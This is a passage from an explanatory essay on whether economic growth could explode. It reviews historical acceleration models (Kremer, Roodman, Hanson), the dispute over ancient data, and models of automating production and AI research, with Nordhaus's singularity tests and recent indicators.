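Human researchers are unlikely to provide that. The OECD expects the world's working-age population to be shrinking by the 2080s, and the share of workers in research can't exceed 100 percent. Even raising that share from 0.75 percent to 75 percent would eventually multiply productivity by only about 4.6, with λ at 1 and φ at −2, and would leave few people to produce anything else.

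This limit comes from treating research input as a fixed or slowly growing number of people. It no longer holds if research input grows with output, as it can when a richer economy supports a larger population or builds machines that do research. Growth can then keep accelerating even with φ well below 1, if the feedback from output to research is strong enough.

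## Has growth accelerated before, and why did it stop?

For most of history, research input may well have grown with output, because a more productive economy could feed more people, some of whom had new ideas. World growth sped up enormously over that time, but stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, after richer families began to have fewer children.

### The record since 10,000 BC

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) estimates world output by combining population figures from McEvedy and Jones's historical atlas with Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person. For 10,000 BC it assumes an income of 400 dollars per person a year in 1990 prices, roughly subsistence. The table shows the approximate growth rates these figures imply.

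| Period | Output growth per year | Growth per person | Years for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.04% | 0.002% | 1,800 |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 0.07% | 0.01% | 940 |
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.35% | under 0.1% | 200 |
| 1820 to 2000 | 2.2% | 1.2% | 32 |
| 2000 to 2019 | 3.7% | 2.4% | 19 |

Until about 1800, nearly all economic growth came from population growth. Average income rose from $400 to only $566 in the 11,500 years up to 1500, then to about $9,500 by 2019.

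Growth in income per person, population and total output stopped accelerating at different times. In the leading economies, growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century (Kremer 1993, *Population Growth and Technological Change*) and has stayed near 2 percent since. World population growth rose from about 0.45 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to a peak of 2.1 percent in 1968, and has since fallen by half (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). Growth in world output also peaked around 1968, at close to 5 percent a year. World income per person has grown faster since 2000, largely because China and other countries have been catching up with the leading economies.

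### Kremer's loop

Kremer's explanation combines two old ideas. One, from Malthus, is that the level of technology limits the size of the population. The other is that a larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use what any of them invents.

Suppose people produce output from land and labour:

Y = A × P¹⁻ᵐ × Tᵐ

P is population, T is land, A is the level of technology and m is land's share of output. Land is fixed, so T can be set to 1. Dividing by P gives income per person, A × P⁻ᵐ, which falls as more people crowd onto the same land. If income rises above subsistence, population grows until income is back where it started. Population therefore depends on technology:

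growth of P = (1/m) × growth of A

With a land share of one third, a 10 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 33 percent more people at the same standard of living. For research, Kremer starts with Romer's equation but counts the whole population as potential inventors:

growth of A = δ × P

Putting the two together gives:

growth of P = (δ/m) × P

The growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so population grows faster than exponentially. If it started out growing 0.1 percent a year, it would become infinite after 1,000 years. Output grows at the same rate as population, so income per person doesn't rise, which is roughly what the table shows before 1800.

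The loop doesn't need Romer's assumption that φ equals 1. With Jones's research equation, the growth rate of population is proportional to:

P^(λ − (1 − φ) × m)

Growth accelerates whenever this exponent is above zero. If λ is 1, φ is 0 and land's share is one third, the exponent is two thirds, so doubling the population raises its growth rate by about 60 percent. Growth can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the number of people looking for them rises fast enough to compensate.

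However, Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, notes that the model may not predict acceleration if φ is estimated from recent data. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a φ of −2 for the American economy. With that value and the same land share, the exponent is exactly zero and population grows at a constant rate. If the land share is instead 0.1, which Kremer considers when he adds capital to the model, the exponent would be about 0.7. So the modern evidence on research doesn't settle whether the loop was strong enough in the past to accelerate growth.

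### How Kremer tested it

Kremer compared population growth with population size in 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. In his main estimates, each additional billion people was associated with about 0.5 percentage points more population growth a year. Estimates from three other data sets ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 points. When he estimated the exponent on population from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, close to the value of 1 in his simplest model.

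The relationship no longer holds. If it did, a world population of more than 8 billion would be growing over 4 percent a year, but it is growing about 1 percent or less.

The same pattern could arise if advances in technology sped up further advances and population merely grew in response. Kremer calculates that this would require φ to be about 4. He says technology doubled after the Second World War. With φ at 4, that doubling would have made technical progress eight times faster, but nothing like that happened.

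He also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges that had connected several parts of the world. The separated populations started with similar technology and had almost no contact for more than 11,000 years. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced most by the time Europeans reached the Americas.

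| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

In 1500, the order of regions by technology matched their order by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australia had hunters and gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools. Tasmanians had neither tool and had lost the ability to make bone ones. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area made no difference, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

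This evidence is better than the long population series in one respect, since we can see that Tasmania fell behind without knowing the world's population in 5000 BC. But it covers only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could farm. The model also predicts the ranking of the regions better than their population densities. When Kremer set it to match the density of the Old World, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of his estimate of the actual density.

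Kremer's theory doesn't imply that populous countries should be richer or grow faster today. Belgium, for example, can use inventions from everywhere, so the size of its own population hardly affects its level of technology.

### How the loop broke

Kremer's simplest model assumes that population adjusts immediately to better technology. In reality the adjustment takes decades, and population can grow only so fast. If land earns one third of income, population growth of 2.1 percent a year, the highest global rate on record, offsets technical progress of only 0.7 percent a year. Once technology improves faster than that, income per person has to rise.

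In Kremer's fuller model, higher income at first leads to more surviving children, but beyond some level it leads to fewer. Rising income therefore ends the acceleration, even without famine or a shortage of ideas. Worldwide, average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites.

Economists have proposed several reasons why richer parents have fewer children. In Oded Galor and David Weil's "unified growth theory" of 2000, faster technical change makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Jones's 2001 model puts more weight on the time it takes to raise a child, which costs parents more in lost earnings as wages rise. Jones fitted that model to population and income since 25,000 BC, with φ at about 0.5. He also gives a large role to better rewards for inventors,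 which led people to put more effort into finding ideas.

After this demographic transition, higher output no longer leads to a larger population. The research equation can stay the same, but the number of potential researchers grows at a rate that depends little on technology, and growth settles towards λn/(1 − φ). *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites the ability of semi-endogenous models to explain both the earlier acceleration and its end as a point in their favour.

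Jones's explanation doesn't fit the American data perfectly. Population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed fairly steady. For the explanation to hold, the growing share of people in research, and other temporary gains, must have offset slower population growth for a very long time.

### Accounts without a population loop

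Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (2002) explains the Industrial Revolution without relying on larger populations to produce more ideas. Their model economy has two ways of producing the same good, an older one that needs land, labour and capital and a newer one that needs only labour and capital. They assume that both methods improve at constant rates.

At first the newer method is so unproductive that nobody uses it. Technical progress in the older method supports a larger population, while living standards stay flat. Once the newer method becomes productive enough to use, workers and capital move into it. Since the newer method doesn't need land, population growth no longer pushes income per person down. If the newer method's productivity rises 1.3 percent a year and capital's share is one third, income per person eventually grows about 2 percent a year.

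In this account, growth moves from one steady rate to another, and the measured acceleration is the transition between them. The model fits two centuries of steady growth at the frontier more naturally than the simplest version of Kremer's model does. Its weakness is that it assumes constant rates of progress, so it can't explain why the newer method kept improving during the thousands of years when nobody used it.

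The economist Robin Hanson treats history as a series of such changes. His 2000 model, as Roodman describes it, adds together several economies that each grow exponentially. Each new economy starts out tiny but grows faster than the earlier ones, so total growth jumps when it eventually overtakes them. The main jumps correspond to toolmaking, farming and industry.

This model appeals to people who expect another jump because, on rough numbers, past jumps sped up growth by similar factors. Kremer's population figures imply that before 10,000 BC the human population took nearly 100,000 years or more to double. World output then doubled about every 1,600 years until 1500, and has doubled about every 30 years since 1820. Each change shortened the doubling time by a factor of 50 to 60, and another change of that size would give an economy that doubles in about half a year. Hanson's own statistics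 suggest a doubling time of days or weeks. But two or three past transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and the model doesn't identify what would cause the next one.

### Roodman's random hyperbola

Roodman tested whether one continuous process could produce the whole record, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as random variation around it. His equation is, in simplified form:

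growth of Y = s × Yᴮ + δ + random shocks

Here s is a constant, δ allows for depreciation, and B measures how growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, average growth is constant. If B is above zero, larger economies grow faster, and without shocks, output eventually reaches infinity. A shock affects all later output, so a plague or an early invention can shift the timing of later growth by centuries.

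He chose the values that made each observed level of world output most probable, given the level before it. His preferred estimate uses data from 10,000 BC to 2019 and puts B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The growth rate therefore doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories, and actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the results.

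Starting from output in 2019, the median simulated path reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Under the model, output almost certainly becomes infinite at some point. With other choices of data, the median falls between 2041 and 2060.

The model is much less accurate at predicting data it wasn't fitted to. Roodman fitted it to the years before each observation and checked where the new figure fell in the range of predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the model underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution. All four observations since 1990 were unusually low compared with its predictions.

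The singularity formula overpredicts recent growth. With B at 0.55 and 28 years left before a singularity, it predicts growth of about 6.5 percent a year, but actual growth from 2000 to 2019 averaged 3.7 percent. For 2026 it predicts almost 9 percent, about three times the actual rate. The median predicted date for the singularity was 2031 with data up to 2000, and 19 more years of data moved it to 2047.

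Population growth also departed from an earlier prediction of this kind. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and calculated, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

Roodman interprets the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast. He thinks the economy could collapse as well as take off. In one of his simulations, faster growth uses up natural resources and output falls to zero. He also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than instability, since a model in which all inputs depend on output almost never produces steady growth.

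That argument relies on the assumption that all inputs depend on output. Population no longer grows in response to higher output, which is a good explanation for why the world left Roodman's curve. The curve can suggest how growth behaves while the feedback from output to inputs is working, but it can't predict when something might restore that feedback.

### The dispute over ancient data

Garfinkel mainly objects that most of the early figures are too unreliable to show any trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, makes a related criticism of the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, who often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy. Economists who use such numbers to study how population and the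 economy affect each other may partly be rediscovering the atlas's assumptions.

Kremer anticipated some of this, arguing that random errors should hide the pattern he found, because underestimating population in one year makes the growth that follows look too fast. He also thought McEvedy and Jones believed in bursts of growth followed by plateaus, and that this belief would bias their figures against his model.

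Some early output figures are also partly inferred from population. DeLong (1998) estimated ancient incomes from population growth, using a relationship he had observed in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Roodman rejected that method but filled gaps by assuming that income rose along with population. His series therefore shows world income falling slightly in the century of the Black Death, although income in England rose a good deal. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rises roughly in line with the size of the economy, but it uses DeLong's data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

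These errors hardly affect Roodman's singularity date. When he multiplied or divided the oldest figures by about 2.7, and changed later ones by less, the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. The errors matter much more for deciding whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a single break.

Garfinkel argues that one break around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well. An economy that doesn't grow before 1700 and then grows 2 percent a year would also pass a test like Kremer's, because it would be small when growth was slow and large when growth was fast. When Garfinkel started in 10,000 BC and added the data points in order, population size had no statistically significant effect on growth until the data reached about 1750. Giving longer periods more weight made the effect significant earlier, but mostly because of one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BC. Kremer himself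 could find a break in 1800 if he ended his data in 1960.

Some archaeological evidence supports Garfinkel. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* estimates population from the number of dated remains in each period. It finds that population grew about 0.04 percent a year during most of the last 12,000 years, at the same rate in societies adopting farming as in those that kept foraging. If population rose 50-fold over that time, Kremer's simplest model would imply a 50-fold increase in the growth rate, and an exponent of 0.55 would still imply about a ninefold increase.

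Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputes these conclusions in a comment on Garfinkel's post. He accepts that the data from AD 1 to 1500 are very noisy, but thinks discarding them mostly leaves people with their prior views. He doubts that radiocarbon counts can track growth when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. A model with a series of separate growth rates also needs more parameters than one with a single accelerating curve, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. Growth after 1500, where the data are best, rose over several centuries instead of jumping.

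That last point is weaker than it looks, because a sudden change in one region can look gradual in a world total. Suppose 5 percent of the world economy switches to 2 percent growth while the rest grows 0.1 percent. World growth would start at 0.2 percent and take about 150 years to reach 1 percent.

In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman says the important question is whether B is above zero, not whether it equals 1 as in Kremer's simplest model. He is open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all of these episodes are in the past. But accelerating in episodes doesn't rule out a singularity, since each of Hanson's growth modes is much faster than the one before.

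There is strong evidence for at least one large, lasting increase in growth, but only weak evidence that growth accelerated smoothly over 10,000 years. Even if it did, that alone wouldn't imply that growth will speed up again. In Kremer's model, that would require higher output to once again increase the number of workers or researchers, and human families no longer have more children when their incomes rise.

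## Can automating production alone make growth explode?

Automating production could raise growth to tens of percent a year even if people still did all the research. For this to happen, machines would have to do essentially all the work of making things, including building more machines, and pay for themselves quickly. For growth to keep accelerating, the machines would also have to keep improving. If some of the work still needs people and nothing can easily replace that work, adding machines eventually stops raising output.

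### Machines that take over tasks

Capital normally has diminishing returns, as in the first section's Cobb–Douglas economy, where the same eight workers had to run twice as many machines. Automation weakens this effect by letting machines do some of the workers' jobs.

The economist Joseph Zeira modelled this in 1998 by dividing production into tasks. Suppose there are ten equally important tasks, machines do three of them, and a Cobb–Douglas function combines the results. Leaving out a constant, output is:

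Y = A × K⁰·³ × L⁰·⁷

If engineers automate three more tasks, the exponents become 0.6 and 0.4. Capital's exponent, α, equals both the share of tasks that machines do and capital's share of income.

A higher α makes technical progress more powerful. A 1 percent rise in TFP raises output by 1 percent directly. People invest part of the extra output in machines, which adds another α percent, and those machines pay for still more. The total is 1 + α + α² + …, which equals 1/(1 − α), so in the long run:

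growth of output per worker = growth of TFP / (1 − α)

| Share of tasks automated (α) | Gain in output from doubling the machines | Multiplier | Growth per worker with 1% TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 26% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 5 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | No limit | Formula no longer applies |

With every task automated, the economy becomes the AK model, in which accumulating machines is enough to sustain growth.

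Growth approaches the rates in the last column slowly. Suppose a country with a constant workforce saves 20 percent of its income and loses 5 percent of its capital each year, and α rises from one third to 0.6. Leaving aside any immediate jump in output, growth rises at once from 1.5 to 1.9 percent, but reaches only about 2.2 percent after 23 years.

Zeira's model also fits history poorly. It implies that growth and capital's share of income should have risen as machines took over much of people's work after the Industrial Revolution, but both stayed fairly steady for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain this by arguing that technology also creates new tasks for people, such as web development. Trammell and Korinek doubt that new tasks could protect labour forever, because people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and machines that matched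 all of them could do the new tasks too.

### How easily machines replace people

Another explanation is that tasks are harder to substitute for one another than a Cobb–Douglas function implies. The elasticity of substitution measures this. If wages rise 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using half a percent more machines per worker, the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.5. Cobb–Douglas is the case in which it equals 1. A more general function allows any value:

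Y = [⅓ × K^ρ + ⅔ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

The table starts from an economy with an output of 1 and a capital share of one third, and adds machines while the number of workers stays the same.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the machines | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Capital's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 | 33% |
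| 2 | 3.0 | 16 | 126 | 94% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 4.0 | 34 | 334 | 99.8% |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is below 1, output has a ceiling however many machines people build, because labour is scarce and machines can't fully replace it. The ceiling is 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 5 at 0.8. If the elasticity is above 1, machines increasingly replace labour, and output can grow without limit as long as machines accumulate.

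Whether machines accumulate depends on how productive they are. With an elasticity of 2, output per machine falls towards one ninth of its starting value. If capital was worth 2.5 years of output at the start, each dollar of capital eventually produces about 4.4 cents a year. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, people couldn't replace what wears out even if they saved their entire income. If machines were perfect substitutes for workers, capital could keep growing, but only if people saved more than 37.5 percent of their income. An elasticity above 1 therefore permits growth without extra labour but doesn't guarantee it, and AI would probably have to make machines much more productive as well.

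Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, simulated an economy in which machines get 10 percent more productive every year, the number of workers is constant and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth becomes enormous only after about 70 years, when each machine is roughly 800 times as productive as at the start. Growth takes this long because capital begins with a modest share of income, so improving it has only a modest effect on output at first.

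Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that today's elasticity is at or below 1. Those estimates apply to machines that can do only some tasks, and full automation would change the elasticity.

### When people still do some of the tasks

Aghion and colleagues combine Zeira's tasks with an elasticity below 1. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and machines do a share b of them, output is:

Y = 1 / [b²/K + (1 − b)²/L]

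K and L here measure how much work machines and people can do. With 100 workers and unlimited machines, output can't exceed 400 if half of the tasks are automated, 10,000 if 90 percent are, and 1 million if 99 percent are. Automating more tasks raises the limit because the same 100 people can concentrate on the tasks that still need them. Each such increase raises the level output can reach without permanently raising its growth rate.

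Automation in this model therefore has the same effect as making workers more productive. Automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year is equivalent to making every worker about 2 percent more productive each year, and growth settles at about 2 percent. Two centuries of steady automation are thus compatible with steady growth and a stable capital share.

An exception occurs when automation runs ahead of investment. Suppose machines can do 90 percent of the tasks, but the economy has only enough of them to do five times as much work as its people. Some people then still do jobs that a machine could do, so an extra machine is as useful as an extra worker. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose work Trammell and Korinek review, show that while this lasts, growth resembles that of a fully automated economy. In this example, it lasts until machines do nine times as much work as people.

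Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, conclude from such models that automating goods production can't cause explosive growth, since even nearly complete automation can leave growth balanced. The mathematics changes completely between 99 and 100 percent automation, but they rule out artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) as science fiction. Their disagreement with people who expect explosive growth is therefore mostly about what machines will be able to do.

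### A fully automated economy in numbers

Suppose machines can do everything. It is useful to know how long a set of machines, with its factories and power plants, would take to produce a copy of itself if it made nothing else. Call this the reproduction time. The AK model's equation then becomes:

growth rate = saving rate / reproduction time − depreciation rate

The economy grows 15 percent a year if machines produce output equal to their own value each year, people save 20 percent of that output, and 5 percent of the machines wear out annually.

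| Reproduction time | 20% saved, 5% wears out | 20% saved, 20% wears out | 40% saved, 5% wears out | 40% saved, 20% wears out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | −1% | −16% | 3% | −12% |
| 2 years | 5% | −10% | 15% | 0% |
| 1 year | 15% | 0% | 35% | 20% |
| 6 months | 35% | 20% | 75% | 60% |

Full automation by itself doesn't guarantee fast growth. If machines can only produce more machines slowly, the economy grows at an ordinary rate or not at all. An economy must also save much more to maintain a stock of computers that become obsolete within a few years than to maintain buildings that last for decades.

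*Explosive growth from AI automation* estimates these quantities for an economy in which technology no longer improves, and in which AI systems and people do the same work. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if:

cost of an AI worker ≤ (saving rate)^(10/7) × 150,000 dollars

The paper combines hardware prices of the time with an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the hardware to run one AI worker would cost about 15,000 dollars, and a saving rate of 20 percent would be enough. Rich countries have often saved that much.

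The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. At 50,000 dollars each, people would have to save 46 percent of their income, and at 150,000 dollars, all of it. The lower figure covers computing and electricity, but a machine that does a plumber's work also needs a physical body. The calculation also assumes that machines wear out much more slowly than 30 percent a year. If they lost 20 percent of their value each year, the required saving rate in the 15,000-dollar case could rise to about a third.

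The same paper describes an earlier calculation by Robin Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to around 40 percent, roughly the rate at which computing capacity was improving.

Rising wages could eventually bring about full automation even if robots never got cheaper. In a model that Trammell and Korinek present, firms start building robots to replace workers once:

capital per worker > price of a robot × α / (1 − α)

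With α at one third, a robot that can do any job is worth building once capital per worker exceeds half the robot's price. American capital per worker is about 424,000 dollars, based on the figures in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. If it grew 2 percent a year, a robot costing 5 million dollars would become worth building in about 90 years, and one costing 1 million dollars in about 8 years. This argument assumes such a robot is possible at some fixed price and lasts as long as other capital.

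### When growth is high and when it keeps rising

With a fixed reproduction time, a fully automated economy grows at a constant rate. If machines get better at making machines at a steady rate, growth keeps rising, which is a Type I explosion rather than a singularity. For example, if the reproduction time starts at one year, saving is 20 percent, depreciation is 5 percent and the machines' productivity grows 5 percent a year, growth rises from 15 percent to about 35 percent after 14 years and 75 percent after 28.

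People might save less as they got richer, which would slow this down. Trammell and Korinek check this with the standard equation for how people spread consumption over time:

growth of consumption = (return on investment − impatience) / η

η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If impatience is 2 percent and η is 2, consumption grows 4 percent a year when the return is 10 percent and 9 percent a year when it is 20 percent. As machines become more productive, they earn a higher return, so consumption growth keeps rising. Lower saving would stop the acceleration only if η rose without limit as people got richer.

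Land and other natural resources are a stronger constraint, because nobody can build more of them. Trammell and Korinek treat them as an input that receives about 5 percent of income and is combined with everything else by a Cobb–Douglas function. Full automation then raises α from one third to 0.95, and the multiplier from 1.5 to 20. With TFP growth of 1 percent a year, output growth would eventually rise to 20 percent a year but no higher. Reaching that rate could take a very long time. With the same saving and depreciation as before, if capital was worth 2.5 years of output when automation was complete, growth would start at about 4 percent and reach only 8 percent after 55 years. If machines could reproduce themselves in one year, growth would start at about 15 percent.

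In classifying economies with automated production, Trammell and Korinek assume that research effort shifts from improving workers' productivity to improving machines. "Close substitutes" in the table have a finite elasticity of substitution above 1.

| What machines can do | Output growth | Labour's share of income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitutes for labour | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Growth keeps accelerating |
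| Perfect substitutes for labour | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Replace labour only in making machines | Keeps accelerating | Stays constant | Growth keeps accelerating |
| Close substitutes, with limited natural resources | Higher but steady | Falls to zero | Could rise or fall |
| Perfect substitutes, with limited natural resources | Higher but steady | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |

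An economy could grow much faster without automating everything, even if machines replaced labour only in making other machines. If capital grew 30 percent a year as a result, and consumer goods were produced according to a Cobb–Douglas function with a capital share of one third, consumption would grow 10 percent a year while workers kept two thirds of the income from making those goods. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in consumer goods being exactly 1. With any lower value, labour would limit consumption.

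### Nordhaus's tests and newer data

Signs that an economy is approaching this kind of growth should appear in ordinary statistics. Nordhaus proposed six tests, applied them to American data up to about 2015 and concluded that "the Singularity is not near" (published in a journal as Nordhaus 2021). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, last updated on 1 July 2026, uses 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's tests, and finds "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

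Nordhaus found ambiguous evidence on whether the elasticity is above 1. For capital and labour, the estimates were too close to 1 to tell. Information technology seemed easier to substitute for other inputs, although substitution may have become harder for computers and other equipment after 2000. The Stanford researchers leave this test out because timely and consistent estimates are hard to get.

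Productivity growth has not shown the acceleration that would signal a singularity. Total factor productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. Labour productivity grew 2.1 percent a year from the end of 2019 to early 2026, the same as its average since 1947 (Quartz 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 1.4 percent (BLS 2026). The Stanford tracker shows no break in either measure.

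The test of capital's share of income was positive. The share had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year once the share reaches 80 percent, which at that pace would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend has continued since. Labour's share of output in American business outside farming fell to 53.8 percent at the end of 2025, which BLS (2026) describes as the lowest in the series, and then to 53.7 percent in early 2026. If the remaining 46.3 percent keeps rising at Nordhaus's rate, it will reach 80 percent in a little over 70 years, close to his original date.

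The Stanford tracker rates capital's share as strong evidence. Its researchers simulate how each indicator would have moved if its trend had stopped in 2010, and they call the evidence "strong" when the actual value is higher than 95 percent of the simulated ones. An old trend can earn this rating just by continuing, so the rating isn't evidence of acceleration.

Nordhaus also expected capital to grow faster than output, but the ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960, which he counted as evidence against a singularity. The Stanford researchers don't think this evidence is clear, because machines that reproduce quickly would eventually produce more output per unit of capital, lowering the ratio. In the example with a reproduction time of one year, capital is worth only one year of output, well below today's ratio.

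This test was also positive because information technology's share of the capital stock was rising, but Nordhaus calculated that information technology would take more than a century to dominate the stock. The share of information-processing equipment has since returned to its early-2000s level. The Stanford tracker rates that as mild evidence, and the growing share of software and research in private capital as strong evidence.

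In his last test, Nordhaus looked for growth that official statistics leave out. If computers were improving faster than the figures show, industries that use them should have had unexplained jumps in productivity, and they generally hadn't. A report from August 2026, summarised on Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell* page, estimates that official figures understate American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that the chipmaker Nvidia generates in the United States, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. That would be a large error, but far smaller than the 20 percent growth that Nordhaus uses to define a singularity.

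He ran a separate test on consumer spending, using 89 categories of goods and services from 1929 to 2012. Products whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

These results are good evidence that explosive growth hadn't started, but weaker evidence about how far away it is. One example is the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, 20 percent saving, 5 percent depreciation, and machines that can produce their own value in a year once they can do every task. With 99 percent of tasks automated and 1 percent of the remaining ones automated each year, output grows about 2 percent a year, capital's share is about 34 percent and capital is worth 2.9 years of output, none of which would look unusual to an economist. If engineers then automated all the remaining tasks at once, output would nearly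 triple and growth would jump to 15 percent.

A more direct sign would be an industry that could make its products with almost no labour anywhere in its supply chain. The Stanford tracker measures the share of spending on an industry's products that goes to owners of capital, including those throughout its supply chain. In electronics this share is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. Trammell and Korinek likewise report that updating Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 leaves his conclusions unchanged, and that the supply chains for robots and computers show little sign of machines that can reproduce without people.

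## Can automating research make growth explode?

Automating production gives an economy more machines, but people still have to improve them. If machines also do research, better technology leads to more research, which improves technology again. Growth can then explode if this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even while people still do some of the work. For AI software, most estimates put the feedback close to the level needed for explosive growth, with wide margins of error.

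### AI that improves AI

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software. Let A be the software's efficiency, meaning the amount of research work it does per unit of computing power, and let C be the amount of computing power. Research input is then:

R = C × A

Substituting this into Jones's equation, dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ, gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(λ+φ)

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) sets out this derivation, which several recent models of AI progress rely on. With a fixed amount of computing power, the equation is the same as for a constant number of researchers, except that λ + φ replaces φ. Efficiency therefore becomes infinite in finite time if λ + φ is above 1, even when φ alone is well below 1.

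Suppose φ is 0.5 and efficiency starts out growing at 100 percent a year, compounded continuously. If λ is 0.75, the exponents add up to 1.25, and efficiency is 16 times its starting level after two years and infinite after four. If λ is 0.25, the exponents add up to 0.75, and efficiency takes four years to rise 16-fold, by which time its growth rate has fallen to 50 percent. The two cases differ only in how much of the additional AI researchers' work duplicates other researchers' work.

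The feedback also raises growth below the threshold. If computing power grows at rate n, efficiency growth settles at λn/(1 − λ − φ), which equals n in the second case. With human researchers whose number grew at the same rate, it would settle at n/2 in that case.

An equivalent condition for explosive growth is λ/(1 − φ) > 1. This ratio is the return to research, the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research input rises 1 percent. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a return of about 5 for computer chips and one third for the American economy. If a field's own progress supplied its researchers, its growth would explode with a return of 5 but not with a return of one third.

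Ord calls this an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion because A measures how much AI labour a computer can supply, not how intelligent the AI is. The equation may understate what is possible, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

But in the equation, rounds of improvement can also become arbitrarily short. If designing and training a new model always takes at least three months, at most 40 generations fit into ten years, and efficiency stays finite however much each generation improves on the last. Growth could still accelerate for years. Ord shows that growth can accelerate without a singularity even in a smooth equation, for example if the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead of a power of it.

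### When people still do part of the research

Aghion, Jones and Jones, who distinguished the two types of growth explosion, give several examples of how AI could cause one. In the simplest, a machine's ability grows in proportion to some power of that ability, and a power above 1 produces a singularity. In another, capital replaces human researchers entirely. Their third example leaves some of the work to people, both in making goods and in research:

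Y = A^σ × K^α × L^(1−α)

dA/dt = K^β × S^λ × A^φ

Machines do a share α of the tasks in goods production and a share β of those in research. The number of workers, L, and the number of researchers, S, are constant, and people save a constant share of their income. The exponent σ measures how strongly improvements in technology raise output.

The feedback runs through both equations. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output, and people invest part of the gain, so capital eventually rises by σ/(1 − α) percent. A 1 percent rise in capital adds to research, which eventually improves technology by β/(1 − φ) percent. Multiplying the two gives the strength of the whole loop:

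γ = [σ / (1 − α)] × [β / (1 − φ)]

If γ is above 1, each trip around the loop produces a larger gain than the one before, and output becomes infinite in finite time. If α, β and φ are all one half, γ equals 2σ. The economy then reaches this singularity if σ is 1, even though people still do half of the tasks in factories and laboratories, but not if σ is 0.4, because γ is then only 0.8.

Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy makes the condition much harder to meet. With φ at −2, σ at 1 and a capital share of one third, γ is only 0.5 even if machines do all the research. If people did all the research at first and engineers then automated the same fraction of human work in production and in research, that fraction would have to exceed two thirds to meet the condition.

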